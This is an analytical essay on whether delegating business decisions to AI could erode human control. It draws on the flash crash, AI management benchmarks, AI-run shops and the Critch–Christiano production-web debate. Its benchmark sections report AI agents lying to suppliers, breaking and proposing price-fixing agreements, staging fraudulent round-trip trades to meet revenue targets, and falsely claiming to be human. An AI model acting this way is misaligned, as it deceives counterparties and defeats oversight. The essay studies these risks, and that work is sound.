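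By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. Meanwhile, traders who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares had spread the selling pressure to the stock market. At 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop, and most shares were trading at normal prices.

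The clearest failure was in the feedback loop. The program tracked volume but not price, so a collapsing market did not make it slow down. It could even make the collapse worse. If the traders who bought its contracts quickly resold them to one another, volume rose and the program sold faster, much as a microphone in front of a loudspeaker picks up its own amplified sound.

The market also lacked variety in Ashby's sense. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who usually buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, 8% of what the fund wanted to sell. Other buyers had to take the rest, and they wanted a much lower price. The high-frequency traders, the fastest of these intermediaries, traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it, so the market could fail without their programs malfunctioning.

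Alignment was also poor, because nobody had designed a program to keep the market orderly. The ability to set goals was affected least. The fund had chosen an attainable goal, and regulators could still decide what kind of market they wanted. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

Who lost control in the crash depends on which goal is considered. The fund wanted to sell its contracts and did so, though its own instructions gave up control over the price. Some small investors had tried to limit their losses by leaving orders to sell a share if it fell to a certain level. For up to 20 minutes, those orders could add to their losses by selling at absurd prices. The exchanges and regulators lost the ability to keep pricing orderly for 36 minutes at most. American society kept control of its financial system, since its institutions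 could investigate the crash, undo many of the trades and change the rules. The crash was low in persistence on Stix and colleagues' scheme. Its severity is harder to rate because the $4.1 billion was the value of the contracts, not a loss.

The five-second pause appears to have done most to stop the fall in the E-mini. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through, and the exchange then set a new price by auction, as it did at the start of each trading day. The pause began automatically at 2:45:28. Nobody could have thought the decision over in five seconds, but people had chosen the rule in advance, as Wiener advised for machines too fast to correct. People can therefore keep control by delegating some decisions to a machine.

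People restored the rest more slowly. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, the exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous over the following weeks. The SEC and the exchanges also agreed on a trial rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes.

The recovery depended on conditions that might not exist elsewhere. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, which could halt all trading in it, and many people still had a good idea of what the shares were worth. No exchange could pause all of a country's hiring, lending and purchasing while people worked out what had gone wrong.

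### Was there any control to lose?

Some critics argue that people cannot lose control of markets, bureaucracies or politics because they never had it. Chin and colleagues discuss a version of this argument by Watson and Brezovec (2025), who compare political systems to "turbulent ecologies" that outsiders can disturb but never command. Watson and Brezovec consider control a fantasy and think people should try to work with a system's own logic.

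Chin and colleagues accept much of this. No one has absolute control, because every plan can fail and every organisation relies on people with goals of their own. But a shepherd with a good dog can bring a flock home without directing each sheep. Watson and Brezovec recommend replacing control with practices such as watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, which is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. A central bank that raises interest rates doesn't command anyone to borrow less, but it has more control over inflation if people respond to its rates than if they don't.

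The objection does rule out one version of the fourth premise, in which humanity is fully in control now and then gives that control up. The premise must be that people will be much less able than they are now to get what they want from companies, markets and governments, even though their current ability is imperfect.

A drawback of treating control as a matter of degree is that some loss of control then happens all the time. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for it has existed for a long time, and their definition covers a missed flight as well as the end of human self-government. They also let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on context, so two people could look at the same market and disagree about whether anyone controls it.

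A subtler problem is that only attainable goals count, so a society could appear to stay in control by giving up any goal its software had put out of reach. If every employer in a city hired through the same software, and the council stopped trying to help local people into work, the council would no longer count as failing. Chin and colleagues partly deal with this by counting it as a failure when people replace their goals with ones that no longer serve their higher aims, but this works only if someone remembers what those aims were. It is safer to compare what the council can achieve now with what it could achieve before employers adopted the software.

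## Whether AI can make managers' decisions well

The argument's first premise is that AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions. Managers' decisions involve forecasting demand, allocating money and staff, negotiating, and dealing with problems that the usual procedures don't cover. Managers also set the organisation's aims and answer for its results.

By late 2026 researchers had tested AI systems on forecasting, allocation, negotiation and unexpected problems. They had hardly tested how well AI systems set aims, because nearly every experiment began with people telling the system what to maximise. Being accountable for results is more a legal and social position than a skill, and the AI systems in these experiments did not hold that position.

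### Forecasting

New York University's Stern School of Business describes a live tournament in which AI models and experienced people predicted which new ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would succeed. The leading models predicted significantly better than the people.

This is good evidence about forecasting, since nobody knew the answers in advance. But a forecaster doesn't have to act on the forecast. A manager who correctly expects a product to fail must still decide whether to cancel it and what its staff should do instead.

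### Running a simulated company

Most tests of how AI systems allocate money use simulated companies. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models a fictional software company with $1 million in cash and no customers, to run for 500 simulated days. The model set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large customers. It had to infer how satisfied its customers were from sales records and simulated social media. Its score was the cash left at the end.

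Each model had three attempts. Claude Fable 5 finished its best attempt with $12.6 million but went bankrupt in another. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice. Thirteen of the 16 models never finished with more than they started with. A short list of fixed rules, applied without any language model, made $15.8 million, more than any of the models.

The comparison slightly favors the rules over the models, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the rules in the simulator and kept the best. A manager can't replay the same 500 days to find a strategy that works.

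Later models have done better against such rules. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight companies compete in one market for 500 simulated days, each starting with $500,000. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated coffee trading among two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The model under test ran one roaster for 90 simulated days, and another model ran the other five firms.

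| Simulation | Best model's result | Fixed rules | Models that beat the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Claude Fable 5: $12.6 million in cash | $15.8 million | 0 of 16 |
| CEO Arena | GPT-6 Astra: average gain of $117,000 | average loss of $47,000 | 3 of 8 |
| CoffeeBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5: average profit of $15,900 | average profit of $3,200 | 5 of 8 |

Better models explain only part of the difference between the rows. GPT-5.6 Sol lost to the rules in CEO-Bench and beat them in CEO Arena, so the choice of simulation and rules matters too. Models also have plenty of room to improve, since even Sonnet 5.5 earned only about half of Sugiura and colleagues' optimistic estimate of what was possible.

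Averages can hide how risky a model is. If a bankrupt company counts as zero, Sol's three attempts in CEO-Bench averaged about $3.8 million. An investor who owned a hundred such companies might be happy with that average, but someone who owned only one would probably see it go bankrupt.

The results also depend on the aim people chose. In its best attempt, Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8, which came third, lost all its customers midway through. Because the score counted only cash, they could do well by winding the business down. An owner who wanted the company to last would have judged them differently.

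Few of these simulations include human managers. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), another test of strategic decisions, leaves a comparison with business students or executives to future work. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) included two senior finance professionals, who ran a simulated company's finances with the same tools as the AI agents. The professionals scored $152.2 million and never went bust. The best agent scored $78.8 million and survived in 80% of its attempts. But that agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, so the gap may be much narrower for the strongest models of late 2026.

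### Negotiating

Sonnet 5.5 won in CoffeeBench partly by bargaining. It offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, while the other models offered 2–9% less. It paid about $4 a kilogram for coffee beans that cost its competitors in the test $5–7.

Whether this was a better decision depends on whose interests count. The farmers could sell to only two roasters, and Sugiura and colleagues found that much of Sonnet's advantage came at the farmers' expense. Similarly, when Sol replaced the fixed rules in one company in CEO Arena, that company did about $132,000 better on average, but its seven rivals together did $221,000 worse.

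Some models also cheated. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, created Vending-Bench, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business. In the current version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the business runs for a year and some suppliers try to exploit it. In mid-2026 Andon Labs had three models compete and let them email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished first, with an average balance of $11,182. It broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Breaking a price-fixing agreement helps customers, but lying to suppliers could get a real company taken to court.

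Sugiura and colleagues looked for fraud by telling both roasters that they would lose their positions if they missed a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two rivals sell each other coffee at absurd prices, so that both could record the revenue. When another copy of Astra ran the rival firm, the two made the trades in all three attempts, at about 60 times the market price in one of them. Sonnet 5.5 always refused. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud stopped these trades. In the main test, which set no target, the researchers saw no misconduct.

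AI agents have negotiated over real goods too. In Project Deal, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell its employees' belongings, and nobody had to approve a deal before an agent closed it.

### Real shops

Real customers can cause trouble in more ways than simulated ones. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded Claude to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. Claude also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

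The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by December 2025, newer Claude models were running shops in three cities and weekly losses had become rare. Anthropic had given the shopkeeper better tools and a second AI agent as its chief executive. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. Requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more.

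Unusual requests still caused problems. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another employee invented votes in a poll to name the chief executive, and the shopkeeper announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage when they tested a similar kiosk in their newsroom. The AI started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters had also persuaded it to give away all its stock.

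In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also mixed up their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) describes the shop as having no customers and "losing money fast".

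Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that April, run by an agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish required. Andon Labs thinks Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could process at one time. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

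By May the café had taken $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, although much of what it spent went on one-time setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). In November it still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the café's takings.

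The shop and the café show that in 2026 an AI agent could set up a small business and hire people to work in it. They are weaker evidence that AI manages worse than people do, because nobody gave a human manager the same premises and budget, and a person might have struggled to sell coffee there too. Forgotten orders may also be easier to fix than poor judgement, since ordinary stock-control software could track orders.

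### The Remote Labor Index

AI agents have improved faster at completing projects for clients. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

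That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, but the index doesn't test management. A client who pays a freelancer for an animated advertisement has already decided that it is worth having, written the instructions and set a budget, and can reject a bad result. A manager has to decide whether to buy the advertisement or hire another salesperson. If the manager buys the advertisement, its effect may take a year to appear, and the manager will never find out what the salesperson would have sold.

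Scores on the two tests don't match well either. Opus 5.5 and Astra did about equally well on the Remote Labor Index, but Astra earned 2.6 times as much as Opus in CoffeeBench. The two tests may have used different settings, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, a company that used the index to choose a model to manage its purchasing could easily choose the wrong one.

### From a good score to authority

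If the retail company found a model that beat its purchasing manager in a simulation, it would first want to know whether the simulation resembled its own market. Simulations can match real markets in some ways. In *MiniCorp* (2026), which simulates a company staffed by AI agents, customers respond to a 10% price change about as strongly as they do in studies of real markets. But a realistic response to prices doesn't show how the model would handle a supplier who lies or a customer who invents an election.

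The model might also lack tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience and rarely write down. *AI Combines, Humans Socialise* (2026), a report on a business simulation game used in teaching, argues that language models can outperform people at combining existing knowledge but cannot learn from experience as people do. Its argument for this limit is based mainly on how the models work. Mona's eggs lend the argument some support, since any barista would have thought of the stove. But the baristas could explain the problem in a message, and software with access to years of a company's emails might learn much that isn't in any manual.

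Rare events are another weakness, because they leave little data to learn from. A 2024 experiment at the University of Cambridge compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with two students and two executives, each running a simulated car company (The Lowdown Blog, 2024). TechSpot reports that the model did better than the people in many respects, but the game's virtual board was more likely to fire it quickly. It had pursued short-term growth and was unprepared for a market shock. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, the executives made the same mistake, and the board fired them sooner than the students. A comparison with only four people can't settle who copes better with a crisis, but people have little experience of rare events either.

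Manipulation may be harder to deal with. People fall for tricks too, but a trick that works on one AI agent may work at every shop that uses the same model. Anthropic suspects that its AI shopkeeper made many of its mistakes because it was trained to be helpful and so treated customers as friends. Opus 5 lied to suppliers, which suggests that a less trusting agent could cause different problems.

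An AI system also can't bear responsibility. In August 2026 Andon Market dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the shop's AI manager, had written its policy but forgotten it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). After repeated warnings, Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The company, not Luna, is the workers' legal employer (Fortune, 2026). People therefore keep formal authority, but their real authority depends on how carefully they review Luna's recommendations.

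Even if these objections hold, companies could adopt AI before it is better than a good manager at everything. Cheaper or faster AI may be good enough, especially if competitors already use it, and it only has to improve on the person it would replace. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% believed that AI could give better advice than at least one of their board members. The poll measured opinion, not performance, but most boards have at least one director who isn't outstanding.

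Cost can matter as much as quality. Running Sonnet 5.5 for 90 simulated days in CoffeeBench cost about $42, far less than three months of a manager's salary. The fixed rules in CEO-Bench needed no language model, so a company might hand over some decisions to software that is not intelligent in any ordinary sense. But AI can still be too expensive for a small business. A café with ten customers a day can't spread Mona's fees over many sales the way a chain with a thousand branches could.

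The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than the original one. AI systems in late 2026 could not reliably run a whole business, but they could already make some of its decisions well enough to be worth using. That is enough for managers to delegate decisions gradually, as in the case of the retail company.

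## Why organisations would hand decisions over

The argument's second premise is that people will give most decisions to AI systems wherever competence matters. A company might do this because the software saves money or gets better results. Some researchers make the stronger claim that even companies with doubts will have to delegate once their competitors have.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch presented the stronger claim as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful actors and no dominant one.

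The story starts with management software that analyses a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can automate almost all of their own work by letting the software direct the staff and settle some of their conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives. Companies that keep people in these jobs begin to fall behind.

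In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies reply faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more creatively, so they increasingly trade with each other. Suppliers of materials, builders, property companies and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One member writes software that can do engineers' work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired all their human staff on generous terms.

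People now get an abundance of cheap goods, and regulators struggle to understand how the companies provide them. The companies have stopped using banks run by people and pay each other in digital currencies, because waiting for the banks wastes time. Auditors have no records to follow. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Antitrust cases against the companies are hard to win because they depend on showing that consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing very well.

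By the time people agree that the companies' goals threaten them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

The early steps are ordinary business decisions, such as buying software, which a manager can do with one signature. The last steps are much harder to believe, because factories that nobody can shut down would have to withstand police forces and armies. The paper trail also might not disappear, since a digital currency can keep a public record of every payment.

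### Different routes to the same result

Critch anticipated some of these doubts by retelling the story with different details. In one version, companies automate their engineers first, and the engineering software later produces the management software. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports from everyone. But some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, organisations run entirely by software have business arrangements with almost every major company by day 150.

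Critch calls what these stories have in common a robust agent-agnostic process. A group of people walking to a restaurant is a simple example. The process is robust because if one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives if different people lead and follow.

Competition has a similar effect in Critch's stories. If one bank refuses to automate, the automated companies take their business to a bank that will. The outcome is much the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, as long as faster ways of producing things keep replacing slower ones. Persuading a single company to stop, or aligning a single AI system, might therefore change little. Critch thinks people should also ease the competition and help companies find ways to cooperate.

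Critch built the same competitive market into all the variants, so they make the claim clearer but can't confirm it. A reviewer who greatly admired Critch's post still found this assumption unconvincing, because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. Critch also acknowledges that competition doesn't always lower safety standards, and that some industries have competed to raise them or settled at a middle level.

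Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe the same pressure arising without a separate economy of machines. The three are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and an AI entrepreneur. In their account, companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to those that allow it, and soon "replacing human managers with AI decision-makers seems inevitable". People give up authority unintentionally, through a series of small and apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money.

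Their account adds a feedback loop. Once AI systems run some companies' operations, competitors need AI systems to keep up. If a supplier's software sells to the first buyer who makes a good offer, a purchasing manager who needs a day to think will always lose to one whose software replies in a second. AI systems begin with emails and office administration, move on to whole projects and departments, and end up managing supply chains too large for any person to follow.

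Hendrycks and colleagues extend the argument to armed forces, because an army without AI decision-making systems could not stand up to one that had them. The military case matters because a government that may tolerate an inefficient ministry for decades will not willingly accept an army that loses. However, their account of this erosion of control is about a page long and gives no figures. Whether delegation is inevitable depends on how much a company loses by holding back, which varies by decision.

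### A decision that pays the company but not society

The following numbers are only an illustration. A company makes the same kind of decision many thousands of times. A person costs 50 per decision and gets 1% of them wrong, while an AI system costs 1 and gets 2% wrong. Each error costs the company 2,000 and society as a whole 10,000, including the company's share.

| Expected cost per decision | Person decides | AI system decides |
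|---|---|---|
| Making the decision | 50 | 1 |
| Errors, as the company bears them | 20 | 40 |
| **Company's total** | **70** | **41** |
| Errors, as society bears them | 100 | 200 |
| **Society's total** | **150** | **201** |

Delegating to the AI system cuts the company's cost per decision from 70 to 41, a saving of 29, even though the system makes twice as many mistakes. Other people lose an extra 80 per decision, so society as a whole is worse off by 51. Even careful managers who don't have too much faith in technology would delegate if they compared only the company's costs.

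Competition makes it harder for a company to avoid delegating decisions to AI. A rival that delegates can charge up to 29 less for each decision that goes into its product. A company that keeps people in charge for the sake of outsiders must then accept lower profits or find customers who will pay more.

In this example, the company would delegate if the AI system's error rate were below 3.45%, but society would gain only if the rate were below 1.49%. Their interests conflict only between those two rates, so the example doesn't show that delegation is generally bad for society.

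The amount the company has to pay for its errors matters just as much. At the original error rates, it would keep people in charge if each error cost it more than 4,900.

The averages also leave out the risk that many copies of one AI system will make the same mistake at once. If losses grow faster than the number of errors, as they would if many banks failed together, delegation does more harm than the table indicates.

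### When better AI makes people try less

The example assumes that people work just as carefully with an AI system's help as without it. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) drop that assumption in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of bosses and subordinates by giving the boss an AI system that studies the options in the boss's place. The boss then decides whether the AI system or a human employee should have the final say.

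Suppose a company wants to fill a job. The AI system finds the best candidate for the company with probability E. The hiring manager learns the facts about the candidates with probability e, which rises with the manager's effort. The manager's favourite candidate would give the company a share α of the value that the company's best candidate would. The company's best candidate would give the manager a share β of the value that the manager's favourite would. Whoever has the final say picks the candidate they prefer if they know the facts, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation.

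If the AI system has the final say, the manager's effort matters only when the system finds nothing, so the reward for effort is proportional to 1 − E. If the manager has the final say, effort always matters, and the reward is proportional to 1 − Eβ. Because β is at most 1, the manager tries at least as hard when in charge as when the AI system is. In both cases, the manager usually tries less as the AI system improves, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

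In the simplest version of the model, the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, so e equals these rewards. The table applies this version to a manager whose favourites suit the company well (α = 0.9) but who cares much less for the company's choice (β = 0.5). The results are percentages of what the company would get if it always hired the best candidate.

| Chance that AI finds the best candidate | AI has the final say: manager's e | Company's result | Manager has the final say: manager's e | Company's result |
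|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 72.5% | 75% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 83.6% | 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 10% | 90.9% | 55% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 95% |

This company is worse off with an AI system that finds the best candidate half the time than with no AI system, whoever has the final say. It does best without AI until the system succeeds about 89% of the time. Above that rate, it does best to give the system the final say, and the manager's chance of knowing the facts drops at once from 100% to about 11%. Delegation might therefore happen suddenly in some jobs, after a long period in which little seemed to change.

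In the model, a company may also profit from an AI system that is less reliable than it could be, because its mistakes keep people alert. It may even want one whose choices annoy its staff. In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) gives Athey's example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased AI system could lead them to read every application so that they can argue for their favourites. If the company lets the system overrule them, it reduces the bias but loses their effort.

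A selfish company sometimes has a good reason to leave decisions with people. But the reason disappears as AI improves, and the model is theoretical, with no data on how much effort people withdraw. It also assumes that the company knows how reliable its AI system is and that the system, when it succeeds, recommends what the company wants. A company that didn't understand the effect could make the expensive mistake of dismissing managers because they added little to the software's recommendations, although they had been useful until the software arrived.

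### How far delegation has gone

Companies have already given software many small decisions about their workers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of the American managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

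These figures exaggerate how much managers have delegated. They include software that only collects data about workers, and many of the tools use no AI. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament by De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), finds that most of the tools assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions. It also shows how much estimates depend on what a survey measures. One European survey found that only 14.5% of firms managed workers with algorithms, while another found that 42.3% of workers were affected. Large firms adopt these tools more often and employ more people, which may explain part of the gap.

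Survey questions about particular decisions are more useful. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software automatically sets the schedules of 24% of workers in the European Union and assigns tasks to 21%. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports 10% for working hours and 18% for tasks, using a different survey, from 2024. The figures for tasks are roughly the same. The figures for hours may differ because of the wording, since a program can allocate shifts without deciding how long anyone works. Desmarais (2025) reports on a study for the European Commission that counted workplaces instead of workers. In a quarter of them, algorithms or AI automated decisions that managers traditionally made.

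Delegation seems to have gone furthest where decisions are frequent and a single mistake does the firm little harm. A bad rota can annoy a shop assistant, but the shop can usually correct it the next week. Across the six countries in the OECD survey, 23% of managers reported software that rewards good performance and only 14% reported software that punishes poor performance. Eurofound also reports that managers are less likely than clerks and machine operators to have software directing their work.

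Senior executives had delegated much less by the start of 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Their method was unusually careful. They worked with central banks and used representative samples of firms. Because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors, staff on the American and British surveys also confirmed by telephone that people held the jobs they claimed.

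One survey of executives found that 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, similarly found that more than half of firms had invested in AI, though many smaller ones were only starting.

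This is evidence against one part of Critch's story, at least up to January 2026. If AI had not yet made most firms more productive, companies without it were probably not at much of a disadvantage. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, but that may be because such firms adopt new technology sooner. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, but that average could include much larger gains at a few firms.

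Surveys that ask whether a firm uses AI, or for how many hours, also don't show who makes its decisions. An executive who spends ten minutes a week approving an AI agent's purchasing plan could give up more authority than one who spends all day editing emails with a chatbot. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy, but 27% of those who used the tools said they couldn't easily follow the software's logic.

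### Would an automated company still serve its owners?

Even if competition leads companies to delegate decisions to AI, they might still do what their owners want. Christiano, whose 2014 posts had imagined PepsiCo under autonomous AI management, put this objection to Critch in 2021. If every company's AI system were aligned with its shareholders, the company would still automate, join the production web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. But it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who want to stay alive. Competition can therefore explain why companies produce so much, but not why people would stop benefiting.

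An aligned chief executive would also tell the board where the company was heading. Christiano argued that if food or oxygen became scarce, an aligned system would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

Christiano also doubted that companies would have to neglect people to survive. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. By Christiano's estimate, this owner's share of the economy would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, leaving the owner about 5,000 times richer than at the start.

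Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are still what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to decide without consulting them, even if it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all boards to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. The boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach.

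Small departures from the owners' wishes could then add up. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time will therefore almost certainly make some wrong ones in a million attempts. Whether those mistakes add up to a disaster depends on whether they tend in the same direction and whether anyone corrects them.

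Christiano answered that a system that keeps its directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is already badly misaligned, so he and Critch disagreed partly about what "misaligned" means. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) resembles Critch's story in many ways, but Christiano wrote it to explore what might happen if alignment turned out to be hard. He thought extra researchers would help most by working on alignment, while Critch wanted more of them to work on how companies and countries could reach agreements.

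Another participant in the exchange argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments as well as boards, and that a handful of powerful states could then force companies to slow down. Those states would have every reason to do so if the alternative was their own destruction. Critch was less confident and estimated at least a 10% chance that such a gradual loosening of control, in two or more competing cultures, would lead to human extinction this century.

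The exchange shows that competition can explain why boards stop checking AI systems' decisions. This supports the premise that organisations would hand decisions over, but not the whole argument. For the owners to suffer, the AI systems must also be misaligned, or companies and governments must fail to act on a clear warning.

Christiano's objection is also more reassuring for shareholders than for everyone else. In the cost example, the AI system could serve the company's owners perfectly by saving them 29 per decision, while other people lost 80. Loyalty to the owners would not protect those people, so they would need some other safeguard.

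### What can hold companies back

Courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the company in the cost example pays nothing for an error unless the victim sues and wins the full 10,000. If half of the victims sue and win, the company expects to pay 5,000 per error. A person then costs it 100 per decision and the AI system 101, so it keeps the person. If only a third of the victims win, the person costs about 83 and the AI system about 68, so the company hands the decisions to the AI system.

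Liability works best when an error does serious harm to someone who can prove what caused it, such as a patient injured by a surgical robot. It works badly when many people each lose a little, or when nobody can tell which decision caused the harm. Among managers who used the tools in the OECD survey, the most common concern, at 28%, was unclear accountability for a wrong decision.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the effect of liability. If an insurer charges more when software decides, the company pays for the extra errors before they happen. But the insurer has to know the error rate to set that premium, which is difficult for a new system that changes every few months. If the premium is the same whoever decides, the company has little reason to care about the errors it is insured against, and may compare only the 50 it pays a person with the 1 it pays for software. An insurer might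 also refuse to cover AI decisions at all, for fear that one fault in a popular model would bring claims from a thousand companies on the same day. Companies that couldn't afford to pay for the damage themselves would then have a strong reason not to hand decisions over.

Customers can take their business elsewhere only if they notice the difference and have somewhere to go. A customer who buys a loaf of bread doesn't know whether a person or a program chose the flour supplier. A job applicant rejected by software isn't a customer. And if every bank in town uses the same lending software, an unhappy borrower gains nothing by switching.

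Weak competition can slow delegation too. A monopoly or a tax office can keep people in charge for years without a rival undercutting it, though it may still want to cut its costs. Firms that had adopted none of the tools in the OECD survey most often cited cost. In every country except the United States, the next most common reason was staff resistance. But De Micheli and colleagues report that unionised workplaces often use more of these tools. Unions may have more influence over how a firm uses them than over whether it buys them.

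Professional rules can prevent delegation even when it would be cheaper for everyone in the market. If only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug, a clinic can't gain an advantage by letting software do it, as long as regulators enforce the rule and patients can't easily go to a clinic in a country that lacks such a rule. This removes the pressure that Critch describes, because competitors have to employ doctors too.

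But a rule that requires only a signature may leave people with little more than formal authority. In the cost example, the company could pay a professional 2 to sign each of the AI system's decisions without reading it. Its total cost would rise from 41 to 43, still far below the 70 it pays for a person's full attention, and the error rate would stay at 2%. The rule can protect people only if the professional has enough time to study the case and can disagree without being punished for slowing things down.

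## Whether people left in charge can still oversee AI decisions

Human oversight is a person's ability to follow what an AI system does, judge it, and stop or change it. If oversight works, companies and governments can delegate a great deal to AI and stay in control. That depends more on whether people notice when they should intervene than on whether they have the right to. A professional who has time to study each case and is free to disagree may still let a bad decision through.

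### Why people don't use a veto

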